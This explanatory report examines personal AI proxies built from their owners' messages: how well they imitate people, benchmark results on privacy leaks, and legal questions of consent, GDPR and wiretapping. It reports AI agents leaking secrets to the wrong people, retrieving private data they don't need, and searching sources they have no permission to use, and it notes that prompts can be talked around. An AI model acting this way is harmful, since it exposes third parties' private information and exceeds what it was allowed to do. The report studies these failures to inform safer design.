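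People notice a proxy's style at once, but they may discover a wrong opinion only much later. If Maya's proxy writes in her clipped manner, her colleagues have less reason to doubt that its views are also hers. Fine-tuning is therefore the easiest way to make a proxy convincing without making it accurate. In a pairwise comparison, judges preferred the system with both fine-tuning and retrieval to fine-tuning alone 61% of the time, and to retrieval alone 69% of the time. Retrieval is the better starting point for an owner who cares about accuracy, though one who only wants to be recognised can begin with fine-tuning.

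Software that compares writing styles may be harder to fool than people. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that such software is not fooled by models that imitate a writer from a prompt, without further training.

### The Personal Imitation Game

Before entering their proxy in the Illinois imitation game, Wellyanto and colleagues measured how well friends can recognise one another in text. They recruited ten groups of three friends. In each round, one person questioned the other two without being told who was who, and tried to tell a particular friend from the one impersonating them. The questioner picked correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance. Questioners' average confidence was 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong.

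The researchers then recruited 20 friends of the lead author, who had known him for an average of six and a half years. The questioner chose the proxy in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend imitating the lead author, and in 7 of 20 rounds against the lead author himself.

Too few rounds were played to show that the proxy imitates the lead author better than his friends do, but not as well as he plays himself. A fair coin produces a split at least as lopsided as the proxy's 7 to 3 against friends about a third of the time, and one at least as lopsided as the lead author's 13 to 7 against the proxy about a quarter of the time. To rule out chance by the usual standard, the proxy would have had to win nine of its ten rounds, or the lead author fifteen of his twenty. Wellyanto and colleagues accept this and offer the ranking as a hypothesis.

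The rules also helped the proxy. Players discussed an invented emergency, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?" Banning such questions kept the game from being trivial but removed the easiest way for a friend to expose a proxy. In the twenty rounds against the proxy, the lead author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

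In the conversations, the proxy gave itself away mostly by overdoing its owner's style. His friends noticed too many emojis, the same greeting ("Yo bruh") three times in the same format, and "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation when he usually says it at the end. The model had picked up his favourite phrases but not when he uses them. It also repeated itself, despite an instruction in the prompt not to, and summed up several people's points in one tidy paragraph.

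It was also too agreeable. When one friend insulted the player's competence, it didn't reply, and the friend said that the real man "would've pushed back". Another expected him to take more initiative. The researchers point out that instructions to stay on topic may have discouraged arguments. But Peng and colleagues found a similar fault in the survey twins, which matched their owners less well on questions where one answer looks better to other people, and tended to give the more respectable answer. A proxy that is slow to object is a particular danger for Maya, whose colleagues rely on her to say when a design is wrong.

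The proxy rarely invented facts about its owner, but it also seldom used the facts it had. One friend correctly identified the lead author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The proxy saw the same exchange but did not respond to it. In another chat, it brought up for no apparent reason the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian monument in New York's Metropolitan Museum. The friend was not sure the lead author had ever been to New York.

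### Three minutes with a familiar voice

Shi and colleagues built systems for 12 people and had 114 of their acquaintances, including relatives, chat for three minutes at a time with either the real person or a model. The participants knew they might be talking to an AI, and after each chat they said whether they thought they had been.

The best system was a small open model with fine-tuning and a memory of the person's life. It passed as the person in 44% of chats, and the same model without the memory passed in 42%. Larger models given only a prompt, a sample chat and the same memory did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25% of chats, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5% and GPT-4o in 5%. The larger models were too polished and too enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones sounded right but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion mid-conversation.

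Friends and relatives recognised the real people as human in only 71% of chats, so a proxy's pass rate should be compared with that figure, not with 100%. The memory helped mainly with questions about the person's life, such as a favourite holiday, where the proxy's average rating for seeming human rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7. On general topics such as pineapple on pizza, the rating fell slightly. This agrees with the division between style and opinion found in the ten-year archive.

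Three minutes of small talk is an easy test in some ways. A proxy that answers a family's messages for a year will face questions that no one planned, and relatives will have many more chances to notice a mistake. But people can stay wary for three minutes, and Wellyanto and colleagues expect that a proxy that fools suspicious judges would pass more easily in ordinary life, where people assume that a message comes from its sender.

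### What the tests leave out

The largest studies tested models of people built from survey answers or interviews, some collected for the purpose and others taken from existing surveys such as the European Social Survey. These models differ from a personal proxy in what they know and what they do. A personal archive is less orderly and may contain years of jokes with a brother and nothing about immigration, but it shows what the owner did when a friend asked for a favour, which surveys don't record. Survey scores therefore can't prove whether a proxy would handle such a request well.

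The recognition tests used real messages but only a few owners: one at Illinois, one in the ten-year archive and 12 in the three-minute chats. All three tests used models from 2024 that are now far behind the best. Newer models might avoid many of the faults the researchers describe, such as excessive enthusiasm and repeated phrases.

Among the prediction studies, only the rerun on Claude Opus 5.5 tested one of the leading models of 2026. Its gains suggest that the older results understate what is now possible, at least for opinions. But Peng and colleagues found that their twins did not improve when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that the personal data also limited how well the twins could do. Even when they trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to each question, which the twins had never seen, its correlation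 stayed below 0.29.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would test proxies on the work people want them to do. Researchers would recruit perhaps a hundred owners of different ages and occupations, and get consent from the correspondents whose messages they use. They would build each proxy from a current model and the owner's archive up to a fixed date. Over the next few months, whenever a message arrived, the owner would answer as usual and the proxy would write a reply that would not be sent.

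Judges who didn't know whether the owner or the proxy wrote each reply would record its decision as yes, no, a conditional yes or a request for more time. They would score the wording separately, so that a good imitation of the owner's style could not hide a wrong decision. The owners' consistency would be harder to measure than in a survey, because people remember what they told a friend last week. To get around this, the researchers could mix in invented requests and repeat them a month later in different words.

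The proxy's score at predicting the owner's replies would mean little alone, so the same messages would be used to test four alternatives. These would be the same model without the archive, the same model with somebody else's archive, a close friend guessing the owner's reply, and a simple rule that picks whatever most people would decide. If the proxy beat all four, the archive would be supplying knowledge of the owner that neither a general model nor a friend has. If it only matched the simple rule, it would be predicting an average person's decisions and wording them in the owner's vocabulary.

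A separate group of friends would see pairs of replies, one from the owner and one from the proxy, and try to pick the owner's. If the friends were right 65% of the time, the researchers would need about 85 pairs to distinguish that reliably from chance. To show that the friends' accuracy was within five percentage points of chance, the researchers would need nearly 400 pairs. The pairs would have to come from many owners, since one person's style may be much easier to copy than another's.

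The most informative messages would be those where the owner did something most people would not, such as turning down a promotion or lending money to a cousin who never repays it. A proxy that predicts its owner correctly only when the owner acts as most people would adds little, and an overall average would hide this. The researchers should also let the proxy decline to answer and refer the message to its owner. A proxy that would get one request in ten wrong could still be useful to Tom if it asked him about those requests instead of answering them.

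## Whether a proxy keeps secrets

A proxy that shares Tom's opinions and writes in his style also has to be as discreet as he is. Suppose Ruth's manager messages Tom to ask whether she is all right. Tom would say that she seems fine and change the subject. His proxy can draw on two years of her texts about the clinic, and a friendly, accurate answer could get her fired.

When Tom searches his messages, only he sees the results, but a proxy replies directly to other people, so each reply determines what the recipient learns. Hiding all private material from the model would prevent leaks but spoil the imitation. If Ruth mentions Thursday and the reply shows no awareness of the clinic, she will notice. Contextual integrity requires the proxy to use that fact when replying to Ruth but withhold it from her manager. Even a refusal can reveal private information, because saying that Tom can't discuss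 Ruth's health suggests that there is something to discuss.

### Where private facts can escape

The archive is the most complete source, and anyone who copies it gets everything. It often exists in several places, such as the original export, a backup and the searchable index.

Unless the model runs on the owner's machine, the proxy also sends part of the archive to the model's provider each time it replies. Yang and Iqbal (2026), in *PromptPET*, point out that the model needs this text in readable form, so the owner has to trust the provider with it. Providers may keep text for human review or safety checks even after the owner deletes it, and a legal order can require them to keep it.

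A fine-tuned model isn't necessarily safe to share just because it contains no readable messages. Researchers have extracted word-for-word training passages, including personal details, from large language models, according to *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning may also make a model less discreet, even when the training data is harmless. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to be more helpful that brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

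The other routes are the persona file, the proxy's answers, and the actions it takes with other software. Researchers have tested all three.

### What a persona file gives away

Xiang and colleagues published AntiSkillBench, a test of persona files, in August 2026. They wrote profiles of 50 invented people, covering demographics (name, age, gender, race and birthplace), background (such as education and occupation), personality and communication style. A language model wrote 50 questions that each person might ask an AI assistant, of which 30 were general, 10 were about designing a tool and 10 involved calculations. The model then played each person in a three-round conversation about each question, which produced 2,500 dialogues and 7,500 user turns.

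The researchers turned each person's dialogues into a persona file in three ways. Direct distillation writes the file from the whole history in one step. Three-stage distillation extracts the person's attributes, derives rules of behaviour from them, and then composes the file. Colleague distillation adapts the part of COLLEAGUE.SKILL that describes how a person talks, decides and treats others. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote files and then answered questions with them, and GPT 5.4 graded the results on three measures:

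- Skill coverage = attributes of the person that the file reflects ÷ attributes checked
- Field QA accuracy = questions about the person that the agent answers correctly ÷ questions asked
- VocabGain = (phrase rate with the file − phrase rate with no information) ÷ (phrase rate with the full profile − phrase rate with no information)

The phrase rate is the share of a person's characteristic expressions, or close equivalents, that appear in the agent's writing. A VocabGain of zero means the file made the agent sound no more like the person, and 100% means it worked as well as the full profile.

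GPT 5.4 with three-stage distillation had the highest overall coverage:

| Area | Skill coverage | Field QA accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 19.2% | 32.6% | 22.3% |
| Background | 62.5% | 49.1% | 37.1% |
| Personality | 69.0% | 48.1% | 17.6% |
| Communication | 92.0% | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Overall | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |

Across all nine combinations of model and method, overall coverage ranged from 55.2% to 66.2% and accuracy from 43.2% to 56.0%. Overall VocabGain reached 40.0% with Gemini. Every combination leaked, so choosing a different one would not have prevented leaks.

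One sample file depicts a television critic without including their name or any of their messages. But it records that the critic specialises in made-for-television films, tends to ask for a stricter second draft, and uses stock phrases such as "The problem is..." and "To be fair...". It also notes, with medium confidence, that the critic is probably in their thirties and likes to refer to Seattle. A colleague could probably identify the critic from these details.

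The dialogues were more revealing than ordinary ones because the researchers instructed the model to work each person's traits into the questions. Real messages to friends contain more filler. But the method did not need much text. In a smaller trial with five of the people, files made from five dialogues per person covered 50.0% of the attributes, compared with 63.3% for files made from all fifty.

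### Why removing names is not enough

Xiang and colleagues also tested four defences. They assumed that the person could alter the dialogues but had no control over the tool someone else would use on them.

Privacy sanitization rewrites each message as the person sends it, putting it into a neutral form, such as a terse command or a plain question, and dropping personal details that the request doesn't need. Adversarial obfuscation adds an exchange containing false facts to the end of each dialogue, so that a project management student appears to be an engineer in the petrochemical industry. The other two defences plant a watermark, either during the conversation or afterwards, in the form of an odd habit such as adding a short remark about one's mood in brackets when asking the assistant to check a figure. If the habit turns up in a persona file, the owner has evidence that somebody made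 the file from those dialogues.

| Defence (GPT 5.4, three-stage distillation) | Skill coverage | Field QA accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| Privacy sanitization | 51.7% | 47.5% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial obfuscation | 59.0% | 53.4% | 35.1% |

Sanitization cut coverage of demographic facts from 19.2% to 2.4% and of communication style from 92.0% to 67.1%. But coverage of background fell only from 62.5% to 56.5%, and of personality from 69.0% to 66.3%. A person's occupation shows in the problems they bring, and their temperament shows in how they react to an answer, so sanitization can't delete these the way it deletes a name.

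Yang and Iqbal found the same difficulty in real chatbot queries. After removing the identifiers, they could still place the user in an average of 1.93 advertising interest categories per query. In their example, someone gives an age and a town, mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a therapist nearby. Standard removal of identifiers hides the age and the town but leaves the diagnosis. Even without the word "depression", the request for a therapist would suggest it.

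These defences suit people who don't want anyone to copy them, but they are much less useful to someone building a proxy, because sanitization works best on style, which the builder wants to keep. The Illinois group met a similar conflict when removing correspondents' names limited what its system could recall. Without the names, a proxy like theirs can't connect Ruth's new message with her old ones. A careful proxy also needs the names to keep confidences, because without them it can't tell that the clinic is Ruth's secret, which it may discuss with her but not with her manager.

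### If someone steals the file

A thief can load a stolen persona file into any compatible agent without further training, but would first have to build a persona from a stolen archive of 400,000 messages. Xiang and colleagues note that the file can be reused in new settings without access to the original conversations. With it, the thief could write to the owner's friends in the owner's manner, with enough background to seem genuine.

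The owner can't undo the theft by deleting her own copy of the file, and she can't change her temperament as she would a password. A thief may not need the file at all. The accuracy scores came from questioning an agent that had loaded one, so anyone who can talk to a proxy for long enough can recover some of what its file contains.

The watermarks identify copies but don't prevent copying, and how well they work depends on how the thief makes the copy. With GPT 5.4 and three-stage distillation, the planted habit appeared in 98% of files. With colleague distillation, it appeared in 40% of files if planted during the conversation and 30% if planted afterwards, and the agents never displayed it in conversation. Xiang and colleagues think colleague distillation had absorbed the habit into a general tendency to check facts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the habit survived colleague distillation in at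 least 90% of files.

A simpler precaution is to share less. With COLLEAGUE.SKILL, Maya could give her team the file with her design standards and withhold the one describing her manner. The team would lose the impression of talking to her, but anyone who stole the shared file would get little more than a checklist.

### What counterparts can get a proxy to say

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a proxy's discretion in conversation. The researchers used a language model to generate four communities with 48 members and 31,972 documents, including messages, blog posts, purchase records and private chats with an AI assistant. The documents contained secrets, each with a list of the people entitled to know it. The researchers then built an assistant for each member, which retrieved passages from the member's records and imitated the member. Another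 model played an acquaintance and talked to the assistant for up to ten rounds, either asking about a secret directly or steering the conversation towards it.

A typical secret is a surprise 1980s-themed party for a partner called Alex. In the researchers' example, a friend mentions 1980s music and then Alex, and soon learns about the party without asking about one.

They tested five models and measured both kinds of mistake, telling someone who shouldn't know and refusing someone who should:

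| Average result | Ordinary instructions | With an instruction to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that fully revealed a secret to the wrong person | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Conversations that withheld a secret from someone entitled to it | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| Turns that retrieved a secret document for the wrong person | 62.8% | 62.3% |

The instruction helped a great deal, and on average it also made the assistants more likely to talk to the right people. But it had no real effect on retrieval. In more than 60% of turns, the software still retrieved a secret and passed it to the model, which then had to keep it out of the reply. Models differed in how well they did this. The instruction cut direct leaks by Llama 4 Maverick from 18.7% to 0.5%, but leaks by Kimi K2 rose from 14.6% to 18.1%. Indirect questions worked about as well as direct ones, so people may draw out secrets without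 meaning to.

Many kinds of error would be tolerable at a rate of 5%, but disclosure is permanent. If a proxy had a 5.1% chance of leaking in each conversation with a caller looking for secrets, it would more likely than not have leaked after fourteen such conversations. Most callers don't go looking for secrets, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete disclosures, and a hint may be enough for someone who already suspects the secret.

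In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied how leaks build up over many tasks. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and asked models to write messages for them to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate to share from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For a typical message, about seven facts were necessary and 84 inappropriate.

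A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it where it didn't belong in any of five attempts at each task. By this measure GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44.4% and Qwen3 32B leaked 69.1%. GPT-4o leaked the least, at 14.8%, but it also included only 43.9% of the necessary facts, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5. With a single attempt per task, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty.

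This measure is harsh but fair for a proxy that will write for its owner for years. Some errors were obvious. Messages from GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B gave a divorce case number to a company's benefits office and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. Most errors were subtler. For example, GPT-5 correctly gave financial information to a university's financial aid office but included details the office didn't need. Stricter instructions reduced leaks only by making GPT-5 share less of everything, including what the recipient needed.

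### What a proxy hands to other software

A proxy that acts on someone's behalf can leak private information while carrying out a task, even if it never does so in conversation. If Maya's proxy moves a meeting, it may open her whole calendar to find a free hour and then mention her hospital appointment in the invitation.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, measured how often AI models retrieve private data they don't need. They gave ten models 1,182 tasks, all of which could be finished without retrieving such data. In one, a model needed two laboratory results and could request either those or the patient's entire record, including a national identity number and home address. Depending on the model, unneeded private data was retrieved in 6.8% to 52.0% of tasks. Models that finished more tasks generally retrieved more unneeded data, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 both finished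 about 86% of tasks and retrieved unneeded data in 52.0% and 20.6% of tasks, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues instructed five models to take only what the task required. This reduced the rate for all five, but each rate stayed above half its original level. Marking material as confidential was even less dependable. On five of the ten models, follow-up questions extracted private facts more often when material was marked confidential than when it wasn't. The marked and unmarked cases differed in other ways too, so the marking may not have caused the increase, but it clearly didn't provide much protection.

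Hu and colleagues tested how agents pass on private information. Their 2,150 cases include 1,150 invented business procedures, such as registering a patient, taking payment and handing the case to another team. For every private fact, the researchers recorded which tools needed it. A symptom belongs in the clinical record, for example, but not in the payment note. Their basic measure is the number of times the agent sent a fact to a tool that didn't need it, divided by the number of chances it had to do so.

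The nine agents tested scored 92 to 98 out of 100 on completing the invented procedures. But they put facts in support tickets in 51.4% of the cases where they shouldn't have, and in handoff messages in 34.8%. Many leaks were in free-text fields, such as notes and summaries, where an agent can copy in everything it has. Nobody was trying to trick these agents, and the owner would have seen only that the job was done.

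*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) reports the same habit in agents that use websites. It also reports that watching the agents work gave a more realistic picture than asking the underlying models about privacy, so an agent can answer such questions well and still be careless with private information.

In tests for *GapLeak* (2026), agents that lacked a piece of information searched for it in sources they had no permission to use, and misleading guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they found. Telling an agent which files it may use doesn't stop it from opening the others if it still has access to them.

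### Keeping the archive at home

With local processing, the archive, the index and the model all stay on the owner's machine, so no outside provider handles the records, but the proxy can still reveal private facts in its answers. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which people can download and run themselves, leaked 69.1% and 44.4% of the facts in the *CIMemories* test, so an owner who chose one for privacy could end up with a less discreet proxy. Training may fix this. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a much smaller model's leaks below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before the training.

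An owner who wants to use a stronger model can disguise the text before sending it. Yang and Iqbal's software runs on the user's device and can delete sensitive details, make them vaguer, replace them, or surround them with plausible false ones and then filter the model's answer. Adding false details protected users 45.3% better than deleting or blurring true ones. But they tested single queries and excluded providers that compare many queries over time. A proxy sends text about the same friends every day, so the true details would recur while the false ones changed.

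### A separate archive for each audience

The *PrivacyBench* results suggest that leaks are best stopped before retrieval. If the software searches only Tom's conversation with Ruth when Ruth writes, and only his work email when her manager does, the model can't tell the manager about the clinic, because the clinic is not in its prompt. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) and *Authorization Before Context* (2026) propose such designs. Separating the records should also keep the proxy from using the same blended manner with everybody, as the Illinois system did.

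Separating records by audience fails if any component shared between audiences was built from the whole archive, such as a fine-tuned model or a single persona file used in every conversation. A person can also belong to more than one audience. Ruth's manager may be in Tom's running club, where somebody mentioned the clinic, and the friend helping with Alex's party may share a group chat with Alex. The software must also verify that the person writing from Ruth's number is Ruth.

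Secrets are harder still to keep in groups. *PiSAs* (2026) tests agents that serve several users at once. When those agents exposed information to the wrong user, it was more often needed for the task than irrelevant to it. An agent may therefore be right to use a fact and still put it where the wrong person can read it. Separate archives would also give the proxy almost nothing to draw on when it talks to a new acquaintance, so it would sound like any other chatbot.

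### Answering only from approved material

A podcaster who builds her proxy from published episodes risks little from retrieval because the episodes are already public. An executive can use the same method by approving a set of memos for the proxy to use. Limiting the proxy's records in this way is the strongest protection for third parties, provided that the builder also leaves private messages out of the fine-tuning data and the persona file.

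Limiting a proxy to approved records still leaves the risk of inference. Zhang and colleagues included tasks in which harmless-looking records supported a private conclusion, such as a pregnancy inferred from a list of purchases. If a proxy has a large collection of approved material, a patient questioner could combine it in ways the owner never considered. A proxy may also invent an answer about something private, and a listener can't tell an invented secret from a real one. The greater drawback is that the proxy becomes less useful, because approved memos won't help Tom's proxy reply to Ruth.

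### Having a person check

An owner can read each message before it goes out, much as a researcher monitored the Illinois games. The owner can then catch obvious, serious mistakes, such as a message about the clinic addressed to Ruth's manager. This works only if the owner sees everything the proxy is about to send, including the notes and form fields where Hu and colleagues found many leaks. By the time the owner reviews a message, the proxy has already retrieved the material and sent it to the provider.

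The owner also has to remember what is secret. Tom may not remember two years later that Ruth told him about the job search in confidence. Lennybot is useful because Rachitsky doesn't have to read its conversations.

Checking only the risky messages takes less time, but software has to pick them out. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that instructions in the prompt can't do this reliably, because people can persuade a model to ignore them. They want separate controls that classify each action and block it if necessary. These controls would still have to recognize when a sentence that is harmless to Ruth would harm her if her manager read it, and the models in these tests often failed to make that distinction.

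## Whose permission the law requires

Even if Tom's proxy never mentions the clinic to anyone but Ruth, he built it partly from her messages, and the law may give her a say in that. How much depends on where they live, what Tom uses the proxy for, and whether the records are texts or recordings. Few laws mention personal proxies, so lawyers work from older rules on data protection, wiretapping and the commercial use of names and faces.

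### What the owner agrees to

In the EU, a company that builds Tom's proxy needs a legal ground for handling his personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK has kept nearly the same rules. Consent is one ground, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a single tick-box can't cover building the proxy, cloning his voice and training the company's other products. For the proxy itself, the company can also rely on its contract with Tom, since it can't deliver what he ordered without reading his records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says the contract ground generally doesn't cover improving a service.

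Using sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, usually requires explicit consent as well. Most personal archives contain a lot of it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that a system can also infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. For example, an AI tutor's records of a pupil's lessons could reveal the pupil's religious views. The ICO tells developers of personalised AI to meet a separate legal condition for handling such data.

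American law often requires less of the company. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Meta of secretly capturing Facebook users' voiceprints. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge found that the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up for an account. In the EU, a general agreement at sign-up would probably not count as explicit consent to being identified by voice.

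California is stricter about replicas that replace a person's work. Since 2025, its courts can't enforce a contract term that lets a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness for work they would otherwise have done, if the term doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. So a California employer who wants an avatar of a marketing executive can't safely rely on a vague clause in her contract.

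### Withdrawing consent after training

Under the GDPR, Tom can withdraw his consent at any time, and the company must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, but the company must then stop using the data and delete it unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

A company can fairly easily delete an archive, its index or a persona file, but not copies that other people hold. If it fine-tuned the proxy with LoRA, it can also delete what the system learned from Tom, because that is stored in a small set of added weights.

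Tom's data is hard to remove if the company also used his messages to train the general model that serves all its customers, because nobody can identify which parameters came from them. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, but the only sure method is to retrain the model without that data.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, directly or by questioning it, is insignificant. A model trained to answer as Tom could hardly meet that standard, so his right to have data erased should cover the model as well as the archive. It is less clear whether a regulator would order a company to retrain a large general model because one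 customer had left. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete entire models, beginning with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but it did so because they had misused customers' data. It is safer for an owner to find out, before uploading anything, whether the company will use his records to train anything besides his own proxy.

### The household exemption

Ruth has agreed to nothing, and Tom can't consent on her behalf. In Europe, whether the GDPR protects her depends first on its household exemption, which covers what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The regulation's preamble gives letter-writing, address books and social networking as examples, if they have no connection with professional or commercial activity.

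The European Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who worked for a Swedish parish, used her home computer to make web pages for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 of her colleagues, in some cases with full names, telephone numbers and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist took them down when she learned that some colleagues objected, but prosecutors charged her anyway. The court ruled in 2003 that the exemption covers activities in a person's private or family life, which clearly don't include publishing data on the internet to an indefinite number of people. It also held that her mention of the colleague's injury counted as health data.

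František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after several attacks on his family and property. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath, and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke one of his windows with a catapult, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom complained that Ryneš had filmed him without consent. In 2014 the court held that filming a public space, even in part, was not a "purely" personal activity. It added that Ryneš might still have had a lawful ground for filming, since he was protecting his home and family. A person who loses the exemption therefore has to follow the rules but may still be able to continue filming.

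Both judgments applied the law that the GDPR replaced, but the wording of the exemption hardly changed. Neither involved AI, so applying them to proxies requires some interpretation.

Tom's private searches are the easiest case. The court said in Ryneš that correspondence remains exempt even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives. If Tom asks an AI what Ruth has told him about the clinic and reads the answer himself, he is using his own correspondence in a new way, so the exemption probably covers him. It probably also covers him if the proxy drafts a reply to Ruth from her own messages.

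Maya's proxy falls outside the exemption because she uses it for work. Her employer is probably the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. If Maya built the proxy without her employer's knowledge, she may be the controller herself. The controller doesn't need consent from every colleague who appears in her email, and consent would be a weak ground because employees can seldom refuse an employer freely. It can instead rely on "legitimate interests", which requires a real need for the data and a fair balance with the interests of the people in it. It must also tell those people what it is doing and consider their objections. A proxy limited to Maya's design reviews would pass this test more easily than one that also used her team's private chats.

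A proxy open to the public resembles Lindqvist's web pages because it lets an indefinite number of people draw on the messages. Tom might argue that he publishes nothing until the proxy reveals something, whereas any visitor could see Lindqvist's pages, but the leaks measured in *PrivacyBench* make it hard to say that the contents stay private. If the exemption doesn't apply, legitimate interests might justify his use of ordinary chatter, but not his use of what Ruth wrote about her treatment. Health data needs one of a shorter list of grounds, and the only realistic one is her explicit consent.

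Ruth has less legal protection in the United States, which has no federal data protection statute of this breadth. She does own the copyright in any message original enough to qualify, because the recipient of a letter owns only the paper. The novelist J. D. Salinger relied on this rule in 1987 to stop a biographer from quoting and closely paraphrasing his letters. But copyright protects only her wording, so a proxy that told her manager about the clinic in its own words would not infringe it.

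### What the company owes to people who are not its customers

The exemption protects Tom but not the company whose service he uses. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. The company therefore has duties concerning Ruth's data even though she has never dealt with the company.

Those duties depend on whether the company uses the messages for itself. If it handles them only on Tom's instructions, it is a "processor", which must keep the data secure, use it for nothing else and delete it when the service ends. If it trains its own models on the messages, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal ground for using what Ruth wrote, which Tom can't provide by agreeing to the training option in his settings.

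The Board's 2024 opinion accepts that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training a model. The company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights, taking into account what they would reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public forum may expect companies to read the post, but Ruth, who was texting one friend, would not expect a company to train on her message. Her health data would again need a stronger legal ground.

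The company also has to guard against attacks on the model. The ICO warns that personalised systems may be at greater risk of "model inversion", in which an attacker questions a model to reconstruct its training data, because they process so much personal information. It expects developers to take suitable security measures, including encryption, and suggests two techniques. Federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's raw records in one place, and differential privacy obscures whether a particular person's data was used in training. The ICO admits that these techniques can make a model less effective. Differential privacy doesn't suit a proxy well, because a proxy is meant to reproduce one person, though a builder might apply it to the correspondents to hide whether Ruth's thread was in the training data. The ICO wrote this when such products were new, and it promised further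 work on them.

### Recording calls and meetings

Some proxies draw on recordings of their owners' calls and meetings. Recording a conversation can break the law even if nobody ever uses the recording.

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally allows a person to record a conversation if one party consents, and the person recording can be that party. Tom could therefore record his own calls. However, Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that one party's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or a tort, a civil wrong such as an invasion of privacy.

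California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent to record a conversation. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) has separate sections on intercepting communications in transit, recording confidential conversations, and recording certain mobile and cordless calls. In 2006 California's supreme court applied the all-party rule to a brokerage that had recorded calls with Californian clients from its office in Georgia, where one party's consent was enough. Someone who records calls across state lines should therefore follow the stricter rule. Several European countries, including Germany, make secret recording a crime, in addition to whatever the GDPR requires.

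AI notetakers, programs that join or listen to a meeting and transcribe it, have made these rules relevant in many offices. The host usually switches the tool on. The form and timing of any notice to the other participants vary, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's question-and-answer guide to the lawsuits. Some products let everyone pause the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host.

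### The case against Otter.ai

The leading lawsuit is against Otter.ai, which makes a popular notetaker. According to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*, Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where the notetaker was running. That August he filed a proposed class action, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), under federal and California laws on wiretapping and computer misuse. The court later combined it with similar suits. The plaintiffs say that Otter recorded people without everyone's consent and used the recordings to train its AI.

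Otter replied that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, so it can't be a third-party eavesdropper. In August 2026 Eumi K. Lee, a federal judge in San Jose, declined to dismiss the main claims. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing its models. That was enough for them to argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) adds that the claims under federal wiretap law, CIPA and Illinois's biometric privacy law go forward, and that the judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

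The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The court has not yet decided whether Otter did what they describe or whether it broke the law.

Judges disagree about when a vendor counts as an outsider. Some treat it as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others count it as an outsider if it is merely capable of doing so. Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took the second approach in August 2025 in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc*, a case about an AI system that takes restaurant orders by telephone (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). The capability test is much harder for proxy vendors to pass, since almost any company that receives a transcript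 could train on it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) surveyed the early rulings and found victories for both sides and no bright-line rule.

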